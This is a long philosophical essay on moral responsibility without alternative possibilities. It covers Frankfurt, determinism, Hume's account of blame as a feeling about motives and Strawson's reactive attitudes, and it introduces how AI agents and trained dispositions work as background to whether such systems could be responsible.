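# Moral responsibility without alternative possibilities, and whether it extends to artificial agents

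## The question and the terms it needs

A person is morally responsible for what she has done if others can properly praise or blame her for it. This differs from causing something, since a toddler can cause a fire without being to blame for it, and from having a duty, such as a parent's responsibility to feed a child. People usually take moral responsibility for granted in one another. They discuss it when someone tries to avoid blame, often by saying "I had no choice."

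Philosophers have long seen a general principle behind that excuse, the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) puts it, in effect, like this:

> Someone is morally responsible for an action of hers only if she could have done otherwise.

For most of the history of Western philosophy, it seemed close to obvious that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The Stoics, Augustine, Aquinas and Hobbes all dissented in one way or another, but Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, could still write that "practically no one" seemed inclined to question this principle. He then attacked it with the example of a man who acts for his own reasons while an unnoticed bystander waits to force the same act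 on him if he wavers. Many philosophers now hold that people can deserve praise or blame for what they could not have avoided, because responsibility depends on the motives behind an action, not on whether another action was possible. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had already treated blame as a feeling about a person's motives. This focus on motives now also appears in arguments over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be responsible for anything.

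### What "could have done otherwise" means

If Kurt steals John's lunch in a cafeteria, people would ordinarily blame him. But blame seems out of place if a bully forced him to do it or a neurological disorder compelled him. According to the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), this is because Kurt had no alternative.

An alternative in this sense must be within the agent's power, not just logically possible. It is logically possible for a skydiver who has just left the plane to float in mid-air, but she has no power to do it. People can also be wrong about which options they have. A smoker may feel sure he can resist the next cigarette when his craving would have beaten him, and another may feel helpless before a craving she could have overcome with a little effort.

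Even so, some cases remain undecided. Suppose a mugger demands money or life, and his victim hands over the wallet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether the victim could have refused. He had control of his arm and knew how to say no. On the other hand, he is a rational man who values his life far more than the contents of his wallet, so the threat left him only one course of action. Ability also comes in degrees, because threats, disorders and hypnotic suggestions range from mild to overwhelming, with no natural point at which a person stops having alternatives. This makes PAP hard to apply, but it does not make PAP false as long as judgments of responsibility vary by degree and context in the same way.

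A man who turns violent when drunk may be unable to hold back a punch by the time he throws it, but people blame him anyway, especially if he drank willingly. Defenders of PAP therefore add a historical clause. A person can be responsible for an act she could not avoid at the time, provided that the character she acted from came partly from her earlier actions and she could have done otherwise when she performed those. The clause also applies to praise. According to tradition, Martin Luther told the emperor "I can do no other" when ordered to recant, and people admire him the more for it. On the amended principle, he earned that admiration through the earlier choices that shaped his character. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and philosophers usually read PAP with the clause included.

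Much of the support for this principle comes from excuses like Kurt's. People withhold blame from a kleptomaniac whose urge to steal they think irresistible, or from someone who acts under hypnosis, apparently because these people could not have done otherwise. Opponents reply that such people usually also lack other things, such as the capacity to weigh reasons, and that this may be what excuses them.

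A more formal argument starts from the maxim that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained. So she is blameworthy only if she could have refrained. Even if every step holds, the argument covers only blame, not praise. Someone who does an admirable thing has done what she ought, and the maxim does not establish whether she could have done something worse. A simpler argument is that it is unfair to blame anyone for what she could not help. This persuades people who already accept PAP, but those who doubt PAP tend to think it only restates the principle.

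### From the principle to the denial of all responsibility

Taken alone, PAP excuses people in unusual straits. Joined to determinism, it threatens to excuse everybody.

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) defines it more exactly as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the future, because human beings might never discover the laws. It also does not imply that choices have no effect. If a woman raises her hand because she chose to, her hand would normally have stayed down without that choice, whether or not earlier events determined the choice. Determinism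 also differs from the claim that every event has a cause, since a cause may only make its effect likely. Whether determinism is true is an open empirical question. Some people think that quantum physics has refuted it, and others dispute that.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. A person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise (PAP).
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
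3. Determinism is true.
4. Therefore nobody is morally responsible for anything.

Steps 1 and 2 already yield incompatibilism, the view that responsibility cannot exist if determinism is true. Compatibilism is the view that it can. (Some writers keep both words for claims about free will, which is a separate question, since a philosopher might think free will impossible and responsibility real.)

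The argument depends mostly on step 2. The best-known defence of that step is the Consequence Argument from Peter van Inwagen's 1983 book, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. If determinism is true, what people do follows from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before a person's birth is up to her, so what follows from them is not up to her either, including what she is doing now. This is often pictured as a road. People who deliberate imagine a fork ahead, but under determinism the road that continues from the actual past never forks.

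Compatibilists can resist the argument by denying either step 2 or step 1. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out both replies for the parallel argument about free will. Hobbes and Hume gave the older reply, denying step 2, as did G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer in the twentieth century. On their reading, "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to, which can be true even if earlier events determined her actual choice. Compulsion is a problem for this reading, because it may be true that a man with an overwhelming compulsion would have held back if he had chosen to, yet it seems wrong to say that he was able to. Later compatibilists have tried to repair the analysis. Others, after Frankfurt, deny step 1. They say that determinism may rule out every alternative, but that people can still be responsible because responsibility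 doesn't require alternatives. Neither kind of compatibilist has to believe that determinism is true.

Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to the political movement, reject step 3. They are incompatibilists who hold that people are responsible and that some of their choices are not determined. They disagree about how this is possible. Some think people have a special power to start a chain of events without anything else causing them to start it. Others think it is enough that some choices have causes that leave the outcome open.

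Sceptics about responsibility accept the conclusion. The hard determinists among them, such as the eighteenth-century philosopher d'Holbach, also accept every step of the argument. Present-day sceptics more often set step 3 aside, since determinism may well be false, and argue, as Derk Pereboom does, that nobody deserves blame whether or not determinism is true. Some incompatibilists give up PAP but still think determinism would rule out responsibility, because a person whose actions trace back to events before her birth is not their ultimate source. Refuting PAP would therefore remove only one of the arguments against responsibility.

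If steps 1 and 2 are right, it seems that a man should not feel grateful to the neighbour who collected his mail until physicists have established whether determinism is true. Critics of PAP find this absurd and count it against the principle. Its defenders answer that people ordinarily ignore determinism, or assume that it is false, and might well give up blame if they became convinced of it. Experiments that put the question to ordinary people have so far given mixed results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Criminal law gives some support to both sides, because courts convict only for conduct that the accused had a reasonable opportunity to avoid but pay little attention to determinism.

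### Control, knowledge and two senses of responsibility

PAP concerns control, one of two conditions that philosophers usually place on responsibility. A person must have had enough control over what she did, and must have been suitably aware of what she was doing and its possible consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition, or knowledge condition.

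Suppose John presses a button on a wall that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If somebody grabbed John's hand and pushed it against the button, he lacked control. If he thought the button was a light switch, he lacked knowledge, which also seems to excuse him unless he was at fault for ignoring a clear warning sign above it. PAP is a claim about what control involves, so anyone who rejects it needs another account of control and must still include a knowledge condition. The control and knowledge conditions are not wholly separate. Neil Levy has suggested that people who lack real alternatives can be blamed only if they believe they have some, while Carolina Sartorio has argued that they don't need even that belief.

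"Responsible" also has two senses, which Gary Watson separated in a 1996 essay. In the sense he called attributability, an agent is responsible for an action or trait that expresses what she is like and can count to her credit or discredit. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, writes that the action shows "where she stands on questions of value". Okamura (2023), in *Hume's Passion-Based Account of Moral Responsibility*, gives cowardice as an example. Nobody need punish a coward, and she may have no control over her timidity, but it is hers and reflects on her character.

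Accountability is the sense of responsibility in which others may make demands of an agent and sanction her for failing to meet them. When Kurt steals John's lunch just because he wanted it, John may demand an apology and a replacement, and the cafeteria may shut Kurt out for a week. Because sanctions burden the people who receive them, they raise questions of fairness that merely judging what someone is like does not. Watson's own example is a man whose squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for others. His cruelty may be fully attributable to him while the case for holding him accountable is weaker. Philosophers known as attributionists reject this separation and think that if an action is attributable to someone, that is enough to hold her accountable for it. But where the two senses do differ, PAP is easier to believe about accountability, since "I couldn't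 help it" is a better objection to a penalty than to a description of one's character.

### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations using numbers called weights, of which a large model has many billions. The weights are set by an automatic procedure called training, not by hand. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. Later rounds adjust the same weights toward answers that people or other programs have rated highly, or toward success at tasks such as repairing faulty code. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

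To write an answer, the software computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It usually picks by a random draw among the likely words, so the same question can get different answers. An engineer can switch the draw off, and the software then always picks the most likely word. Apart from small irregularities in the hardware, the weights, the input and the result of any draw determine the next word.

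An AI agent is such a model connected to tools. Surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands to do things like search the web, run a program or send an email. The software carries out the commands and adds the results to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. This lets a system that computes likely words book a flight, or delete a file that its user needed. Engineers call the system an agent because it does such things. Philosophers often mean more by the word, and the engineers' usage does not settle whether the system acts in the sense that responsibility requires.

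A trained disposition is a stable tendency of an AI model to behave in a certain way, produced by training and not by an explicit rule. Suppose a model refuses to help forge a signature, whether the request is in English or Spanish, made directly or as part of a story. The refusals show a trained disposition if they come from the model's weights and no programmer wrote a rule about signatures, but not if they come from a filter that blocks a list of forbidden phrases. Bad tendencies can also be trained dispositions, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the user has just said. An instruction typed at the start of a conversation is not a trained disposition, although the model's readiness to follow instructions may be one.

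Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an AI agent causes harm and it seems unfair to blame any human for it. Some have asked whether the system itself could be responsible. The answer depends first on whether the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) is false, so that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. If it is false, the answer also depends on whether the account of responsibility that replaces it could apply to a system that acts from trained dispositions.

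## Hume, 1739 to 1777: blame as a feeling about a person's motives

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an account of blame in which it hardly matters whether the person could have done otherwise. On this account, to blame someone is to have a particular kind of painful feeling about her, caused by the motive or quality of mind that her action reveals. Hume first presented the account in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, whose second book came out in 1739 and its third in 1740. He returned to it in two shorter works, the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) and the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), and kept correcting them for an edition that came out in 1777, the year after his death.

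### Two kinds of liberty

Hume, in *The same subject continu'd*, a section of the *Treatise*'s second book, distinguished two things that people call liberty. Liberty of spontaneity is the opposite of violence. A woman who leaves her house because she wants some air has it, but she would not if soldiers dragged her out. Liberty of indifference means that nothing caused the choice, so she would have this too only if no cause had led her to choose the walk. Hume thought nobody has liberty of indifference and nobody should miss it, because only spontaneity is worth keeping. In his view, people believe in liberty of indifference because they remember no force when they look back on an action, and they assume that necessity would have felt like force.

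Hume meant something quite mild by necessity. In *Of liberty and necessity*, the section just before, he required only that one sort of event regularly follows another and that people used to the pattern come to expect it. A prisoner on his way to the scaffold expects his guards to stay loyal as firmly as he expects the axe to work. Calling an action necessary therefore means only that motives and characters produce actions regularly enough for others to predict them. Hume argued that a spectator who knows a person can usually predict her choice, even if she feels that she could go either way, and that if she does something odd to prove her freedom, the wish to prove it is her motive.

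Human behaviour may not be that regular. Millican, in *Hume on Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, thinks Hume at best made determinism about it plausible. Hume's own example of a hidden cause is a grain of dust that stops a watch. A watchmaker can open the watch and find the dust, but nobody can inspect a mind that way.

In the *Treatise*, Hume mostly used "liberty" on its own to mean indifference, which can make him seem opposed to freedom. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, the eighth section of the first *Enquiry*, he used the word for something he accepted, the power to act or not to act as one's will decides. He called this hypothetical liberty and thought that everyone who is not in chains has it. Millican takes this to mean that the person did what she willed and would have done something else if she had willed that instead. The older compatibilists relied on this conditional sense of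 "could have done otherwise".

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* shows that hypothetical liberty requires more than spontaneity. A woman chooses to stay in a room, and the door happens to be locked. She has spontaneity, because she does what she wants, but she lacks hypothetical liberty, because she would have failed if she had chosen to leave. Hume wrote that hypothetical liberty is essential to morality, which suggests that she is not responsible for staying. But his reason was that actions caused by external violence are no sign of a person's passions or character, and nobody has forced this woman to stay. If she stayed to avoid helping a neighbour outside, her staying is as good a sign of selfishness as it would be with the door open. Hume's reason therefore requires only spontaneity, and it allows people to blame her for what she could not have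 avoided, although he never said so.

### From the action to the person

The common opinion was that necessity destroys blame. Hume argued that blame is impossible without it, in a passage that he later copied almost word for word into the *Enquiry*. In steps:

1. An action is over almost as soon as it happens.
2. Blame is a feeling toward a person, so an action can arouse it only through some connection with her.
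3. An action has that connection only if it came from something in her character or disposition that lasts longer than the action does.
4. An action without a cause came from nothing in her.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame for an uncaused action, and people can blame one another only because motives cause actions.

Hume added that if choices had no causes, a man who had just committed the most horrid crimes would be as innocent as he was at birth. His actions could still break every rule of morality, but they would not reflect on him.

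Hume drew his evidence from excuses that everybody accepts. People do not blame a man for harm he did in ignorance or by accident, because its causes were momentary and ended with the act. They blame him less for what he did in haste than for what he planned, because a hasty temper breaks out only now and then and does not affect his whole character. Repentance wipes out a crime, especially if the man also reforms his life, because the act was criminal only as proof of criminal passions, and he no longer has them.

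The boldest of these claims is that repentance removes blame. Repentance doesn't change what the man could have done at the time, so if it does remove blame, blame must depend on more than his alternatives. But many people would say that a repentant thief is still to blame for the theft, even if he may have earned forgiveness. Hume has trouble distinguishing blame from forgiveness, because he thinks we blame a person for a bad motive, and the repentant thief no longer has one.

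The argument is also weaker against libertarians than Hume supposed, because it rules out responsibility only for actions that have no cause. Some libertarians hold that a person's motives cause her choice but leave the outcome open, and such a choice still comes from something in her. Hume had already rejected this possibility when he challenged anyone to define a cause without including a necessary connection with its effect, which he was sure nobody could do. Someone who thinks that causes may only make their effects likely can accept every step in the list and still reject determinism.

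### How the feeling arises

In *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, the opening part of the *Treatise*'s third book, Hume asked the reader to examine a wilful murder and look for the vice in it. The reader will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. He finds the vice only when he notices his own disapproval. Hume compared vice to colour and heat, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind. For Hume, finding a character virtuous or vicious consists in feeling a certain kind of pleasure or pain when considering it.

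Later in the same book, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume explained what causes the feeling. A quality of mind pleases people who consider it if it tends to be useful, or is immediately agreeable, to its owner or to others. Generosity is useful to others, prudence is useful mostly to the prudent person, and wit is immediately agreeable.

Hume used sympathy to explain why people are pleased when a stranger is useful to other strangers. By sympathy he meant that feelings pass from one person to another, as the motion of one taut string sets the others moving. He wrote that if he were present at one of the more terrible operations, the sight of people laying out bandages and heating irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun. In the same way, someone who considers a generous man thinks of the people he helps, feels a little of their pleasure,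 and connects it with the man. The result is approval, a calm and faint sort of love. With a cruel man, the same process produces blame, a faint sort of hatred.

Sympathy is stronger toward friends and neighbours than toward strangers, but people expect a moral judgment to hold for everyone. Hume answered this objection by arguing that people learn to correct for distance. A master may feel more warmly toward his diligent servant than toward Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he does not conclude that the servant is the better man. He knows that he would admire Brutus more than the servant if Brutus were as close to him. People learn to set aside their own interests and judge a character from a general point of view, by its effects on those who deal with the person. They also correct for luck. Hume wrote that "virtue in rags is still virtue". People esteem a good man even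 in a dungeon, where he can help nobody, because his character remains fitted to do good.

### Two readings of the argument

For a long time philosophers read Hume as arguing that the dispute over free will was about the meanings of words. This reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls classical, places him in a line of compatibilists from Hobbes to Ayer. It holds that an action is free if the agent's own desires cause it and unfree if something external does, and that people fear determinism because they confuse causing with forcing. It also holds that blame and punishment are worthwhile because they improve behaviour. Much of the support for this reading comes from the first *Enquiry*, where Hume wrote that the whole controversy had been merely about words and that a few clear definitions would have ended it.

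On this reading, Hume faces some familiar objections. Kant called this sort of freedom a "wretched subterfuge", since a clock also moves its hands by causes inside it. A kleptomaniac acts on his own desires, but few people think he is free. And if the point of blame is to improve conduct, it seems that small children and animals qualify for blame while the dead do not.

In his 1995 book *Freedom and Moral Sentiment*, Paul Russell argued instead that Hume was describing how people come to hold one another responsible. On this reading, to hold someone responsible is to have the moral feelings about her, and those feelings depend on what people infer about her mind from her actions. Nobody could infer anything about her mind from an action without a cause, so blaming her for it would be psychologically impossible, and the question of whether the blame was reasonable would not come up.

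The text supports both readings, once within a single sentence. Hume wrote that without necessary connections between motives and actions, punishment could not be compatible with justice, and no reasonable being could even think of punishing. The claim about justice fits the older reading, and the claim about what people could think of doing fits Russell's. But most of the passage is about hatred and anger and the connection with a person that they require, and these matter little on the older reading. Russell's reading also explains why the discussion of liberty is in the *Treatise*'s book on the passions.

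Reading Hume as doing psychology also helps with an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises. Hume thought that effects regularly follow their causes, and that no one can discover any further tie between them. If so, it is unclear how a motive can connect an action to a person any better than chance could. This is hard to answer as a point of metaphysics, but easier if Hume was doing psychology, because then an observer makes the connection that blame needs in thought, and regularity is enough for that.

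Russell's reading describes how blame arises but leaves open whether anyone deserves it. Hume believed that no philosophical theory could alter the feelings behind blame. A man who has lost a large sum to a robber is no less angry when someone assures him that everything is for the best in the universe as a whole. P. F. Strawson defended blame along similar lines two centuries later. Hume's example makes it likely that people would still blame each other if determinism were proved, but it doesn't show that their blame would be fair.

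### How long a motive has to last

According to step 3, a person is to blame only if her action came from something that lasts. Most scholars, including Russell, take this to be a character trait. Hume wrote that an action is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of "durable principles of the mind, which extend over the whole conduct". On the usual view, blame requires a settled motive, meaning a lasting desire, concern or trait that the action reveals. Chamberlain argues in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and “Durable Principles of the Mind”* (*Hume Studies*, 2026) that this view is mistaken.

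One difficulty for it is that people act out of character. Suppose a man who has never wished anyone harm kills somebody in a rage, and never has such a desire again. If blame needs a murderous trait, nobody can blame him, and yet people do. Chamberlain thinks Hume could agree with them, because Hume allowed a single desire to be a vice. When Hume listed everything in a murder that might be the vice, he named passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but not traits. In the second *Enquiry* he defined a virtue as any "mental action or quality" that a spectator approves of, and he admired the proud silence of Ajax in the *Odyssey* without asking what Ajax was usually like. Hume also thought that a mind is only a rapid succession of perceptions, his word for everything from sensations to desires. None of them lasts long, so a trait can only be a series of similar perceptions with gaps between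 them.

Chamberlain argues separately that the durable principles are short, unbroken chains of different perceptions, which begin before an action, end after it, and include the desire that caused it. Suppose a stranger sees a homeless man, looks concerned, and hands him a £20 note. An observer will infer that she noticed his misery, felt sad for him, wanted to help, and is now pleased that he is pleased. This chain may last only a few minutes, which is short for something durable, but it outlasts the movement of her hand and is long enough for the observer to connect the gift with her mind. The observer approves of her pity, while the chain as a whole is neither a virtue nor a vice.

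Chamberlain adds that if only long-lasting traits could connect an action with a person, Hume's argument would have an obvious gap, because an opponent might reply that actions do have mental causes, but brief ones.

This is a good argument about what Hume needed, but his wording fits it less well. "The whole conduct" sounds like a person's general behavior, and Chamberlain has to read it as the stretch of time around one action. Hume also wrote that people blame hasty acts less because a hasty temper "infects not the whole character". Chamberlain's explanation is that a hasty wrongdoer tends to feel remorse, which offsets some of the disapproval. But Hume's sentence is about how much of the character the temper affects, and he brought in repentance only afterwards, as a separate excuse. Still, he said that people blame hasty acts less, not that they excuse them. The reading that fits best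 may be that a passing motive is enough for some blame and a settled one brings more. On the trait reading, only the settled motive counts, and this difference matters again for AI models.

### Who can be blamed

Hume held that it makes sense to hate a being or take revenge on it only if it can think and is conscious. He imagined an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that becomes taller than the oak and destroys it. The sapling has killed the tree that gave it existence, just as a child who murders a parent has killed the person who gave them existence, but nobody considers the sapling guilty.

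He aimed this example at philosophers who thought that reason discovers right and wrong by comparing the relations between things. If the relations are the same and only the child is guilty, guilt cannot consist in them. Hume anticipated the objection that the sapling has no will, and answered that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. His own theory explains the difference by the sapling's lack of passions or motives, which means its growth reveals no quality of mind for anyone to disapprove of.

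Hume used the example of animals to argue against the same opponents. People condemn incest in human beings but find nothing wicked about it in animals. Hume thought it circular to explain this by saying that animals lack the reason to see that incest is wrong, because the wrongness must exist before reason can discover it. Animals would then be as capable of vice as people are, only unaware of it. Even if this argument works against his opponents, it does not explain why, on his own theory, people do not blame animals, which also have desires and feelings.

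Useful objects are a harder case for Hume, because he traced so much approval to usefulness. A convenient house or a fast ship pleases people who will never use it. Hume explained their pleasure by sympathy with the owner, and he also used sympathy to explain their approval of a generous man. He denied that this makes the house virtuous, because pleasures differ in kind. Good wine and good music both please, but nobody calls the wine harmonious or says the music has a fine flavour. The satisfaction an object gives likewise differs from the satisfaction a character gives. He added that virtue and vice always belong to oneself or to somebody else, and so excite pride or humility, love or hatred. The pleasure people take in objects often comes without any of these passions.

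Hume's account excludes houses from moral blame more easily than it excludes children and the insane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it plainly inadequate on this point, because Hume took it as an ultimate fact that moral feelings are about people, which gives no reason to exempt some people from them. One way to fill the gap is to require that a responsible agent be able to understand moral demands and control her conduct accordingly. Another is to require that anyone we praise or blame be able to feel moral approval and disapproval herself. Hume never stated this condition, but it is closer to his view that people keep up their virtues largely by seeing themselves as others see them. Infants and animals cannot do this, so they lack the virtues that depend on it.

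### Qualities nobody chose

People choose very little of what they are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hume counted age, sex, occupation, climate, government and education among the things that form a character. He allowed that people can improve themselves a little, but thought that a man must already be tolerably virtuous before he will try. He did not withdraw praise or blame for this reason, because meanness displeases people whether a man learned it from his parents or worked at it for years. He therefore had no need to trace a fixed character back to earlier free choices, as many defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) do. In the *Treatise* and in an appendix to the second *Enquiry*, he even placed intelligence, memory and wit among the virtues, because they are also qualities of mind that please.

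Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary, objected to Hume's view with the example of the Roman statesman Cato, whom an ancient author had praised for being good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that these words, taken strictly, praise only Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the objection more generally, as the claim that virtue and vice would become matters of luck, of no more moral concern than a handsome or an ugly face.

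Hume can answer Reid's point about Cato, which assumes that Cato exists apart from his honesty and courage and merely happened to receive them. For Hume, a person is her mind, and she has no self beyond her passions and dispositions that people could praise instead, so admiring Cato's honesty is admiring Cato. People who admire Luther for being unable to recant seem to think this way.

The comparison with an ugly face is harder to answer. If Hume cannot appeal to choice, he needs another way to distinguish blame from dislike of a bad feature. He cannot use the general point of view, because he said that people correct their judgments of beauty in the same way. He cannot use the link with love and hatred either. As Chamberlain recounts, Hume thought that a beautiful palace makes people esteem the prince who owns it, and that deformity and folly can make them hate a person. His remaining option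 is to say that blame concerns the mind, which distinguishes the coward from the ugly man but not the cruel man from the stupid one.

Hume was willing to accept that. He remarked that many men would sooner admit to the greatest crimes than have others suspect them of a blundering understanding. He said moralists distinguish vices from stupidity because rewards and punishments can change how people behave but can do almost nothing for their intelligence. This practical reason leaves out what the victim of a cruel man holds against him and would not hold against a fool who did the same damage. Hume's critics seem to be right on this point. He explains well how a quality can reflect on the person who has it, which is responsibility in the sense of attributability. He has much less to offer on accountability, the sense in which others may make demands of that person.

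### Punishment

Hume gave two accounts of punishment, one of which is based on its effects. He observed that laws rest on rewards and punishments because lawmakers expect these to influence what people do. If nothing caused people's choices, threatening people with punishment would be pointless.

Hume also knew that people want to punish crimes simply because they find them odious, and he explained the ill desert of a vice as a consequence of such feelings. In his account, disapproval produces hatred, human nature joins hatred to anger, and anger is a desire for the hated person to be miserable. This may be a fair description of why people wish to see a criminal suffer, but they cannot tell from it when they ought to act on that wish or how much suffering would be too much. Any such limits would have to come from the effects of punishment or from the general point of view, and Hume did not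 work out how to derive them.

In the *Enquiry*, Hume also considered whether the Creator might be to blame for people's crimes. A man who sets off a mine is answerable for the explosion, however long the fuse. Similarly, if a chain of necessary causes runs from the Creator to every human action, the Creator seems answerable for every crime, and perhaps the criminals are not. Hume replied that people will go on blaming criminals whatever they believe about the universe, because the sight of certain characters immediately arouses blame. He called the question of whether the Creator can escape blame a mystery too hard for human reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have meant to embarrass religion, and notes that part of the passage conflicts with his own theory. For the sake of argument, he had assumed that the criminals would be innocent if the Creator were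 guilty. But if blame responds to a person's character and not to how she came by it, people can blame both her and whoever made her that way.

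## Strawson and after, from 1962: resentment, excuses and ill will

According to Paul Russell, philosophers who wrote about free will in the first half of the twentieth century argued mostly about alternative possibilities and the meaning of "could have done otherwise". In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson began instead with what people feel when others hurt or help them. He claimed not to know exactly what determinism was, and thought he could show that it didn't matter.

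Strawson wanted to reconcile two camps. The optimists, the compatibilists of his day, defended blame and punishment as useful ways to regulate behaviour. The pessimists replied that usefulness is the wrong sort of reason for blaming anyone. They thought an offender must deserve blame, and could deserve it only if determinism were false. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that the optimists had left something out, but he thought it was a set of ordinary human feelings, which have nothing to do with determinism.

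### Good will and ill will

Strawson called feelings like resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They respond to the quality of a person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that person shows toward others. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent him only if he acted out of contempt. Similarly, she will be grateful to someone who meant to do her a favour, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit her.

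People have similar feelings when their own interests are not at stake. Someone who sees a man mistreat a stranger feels indignation, which is resentment on another's behalf, and the man may later feel guilt. Strawson thought all these feelings reflect a demand for a reasonable degree of regard. To make this demand of someone is to be prone to such feelings when she ignores it.

This account allows for forgiveness, which Hume had trouble distinguishing from the end of blame. A thief who asks for forgiveness admits that his victim could properly resent the attitude behind the theft, and he renounces that attitude. His victim forgives him by accepting his repentance and giving up the resentment. The thief's repentance does not mean that he was never to blame, because then there would be nothing to forgive.

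### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson divided the reasons people give for not resenting an injury into two groups, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions. Excuses include "he didn't know", "he didn't mean to", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative". Someone who accepts an excuse still regards the man who injured her as a responsible person, whom she could resent for something else, but she no longer takes this injury as a sign of ill will. Perhaps he did not know he was causing it, or had lost his balance, or caused it reluctantly for a good enough reason.

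Strawson's account explains ordinary excuses without the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). When a bully forces Kurt to steal John's lunch, a defender of PAP says that Kurt is innocent because he had no alternative. On Strawson's account, Kurt is innocent because giving in to the bully shows no contempt for John. The two explanations differ on people who could not have avoided causing an injury but did so out of malice or indifference. For example, none of Strawson's excuses applies to the woman who stays in a locked room to avoid helping her neighbour. A defender of PAP can answer that the locked door is a further excuse, which Strawson overlooked. But he can no longer cite the familiar excuses as evidence for PAP, because they fit a theory without it equally well.

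Exemptions concern the person rather than the injury. A toddler who bites his sister may well mean to hurt her, but people do not resent him as they would an adult, because they cannot yet make the ordinary demand for goodwill of him. Strawson also exempted people with severe mental disorders and people whose behaviour is purely compulsive.

Others tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward such a person. They see him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. They may fear, pity or even in some ways love him, but they do not resent him or feel grateful to him. They can fight him but not really quarrel with him. People can also take this attitude toward a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or for relief from the strains of dealing with him. Parents mix the two attitudes, treating a child more and more as a responsible person as she grows up.

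### Two arguments about determinism

Strawson first argued that determinism gives people neither an excuse nor an exemption. Determinism does not imply that everyone who injures somebody does so by accident or in ignorance, since that would require universal good will. Nor does it imply that everyone is immature or deranged, because not everyone can be abnormal. And when people do exempt someone, their reason is not that earlier events determined his behaviour. For example, they gradually begin to hold a growing child responsible without believing that her behaviour is gradually becoming free of causes.

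Strawson also argued that people could not give up the reactive attitudes even if a theory gave them grounds to. Being in an ordinary relationship partly means being open to such feelings, and he found it "practically inconceivable" that belief in determinism could end these feelings. He thought it useless to ask whether giving them up would be rational, because nobody has that choice. Anyone who did have it would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and whether determinism is true would not affect the result.

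Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, finds fault with both arguments. He argues that in the first, Strawson confuses abnormality with incapacity. Everyone could lack a capacity, even though not everyone can be abnormal. If an epidemic blinded the whole population, blindness would be normal but still an incapacity. Strawson therefore needed to explain which capacity exempt people lack, but he only hinted at an answer, mentioning such things as a sense of reality and a susceptibility to guilt. An incompatibilist can say that this capacity is freedom from prior causes, which everyone lacks if determinism is true. Strawson's example of the growing child makes this hard to believe, but he didn't develop an alternative.

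Russell answers the second argument by distinguishing a general liability to resentment from particular cases of it. People may be unable to lose the capacity for resentment. But if they discovered that somebody had secretly conditioned everyone's behaviour, they might judge every particular resentment to be mistaken and let it go, as a man who is afraid of dogs may calm down when he sees that this one is behind a fence. Derk Pereboom and others also think that Strawson exaggerated what people would lose by giving up resentment, because love and friendship may not depend on it.

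### What changed from Hume

Strawson regretted that philosophers no longer talked about moral sentiments, and his view has much in common with Hume's. Both began with the feelings people actually have, and both thought that no theory about the universe would remove them. But Hume also wanted to explain the mechanism that produces approval and blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he needed that explanation to show that responsibility requires necessity. Strawson largely ignored the causes of the reactive attitudes.

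Strawson also dropped Hume's interest in character and considered only the attitude that an action shows toward other people. A gentle man who kills somebody in a rage shows ill will toward his victim even if he never feels it again. Some of that interest in character survives in the plea that a man "wasn't himself". Strawson found this phrase logically comic but took it seriously, because people resent a man less for what he does under unusual strain.

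Hume had no good way to distinguish cruelty from stupidity. Strawson's account makes this easier, because the cruel man ignored a demand for regard, while the fool who did the same damage may not have ignored anything. But the account is less useful for traits like cowardice, which can reflect badly on a person without showing ill will toward anyone.

### Whether a practice that people cannot give up may be unfair

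Even if people cannot stop resenting one another, their resentment may still be unfair. Russell observes that their psychology would then be disturbing, but it would not make their resentment appropriate.

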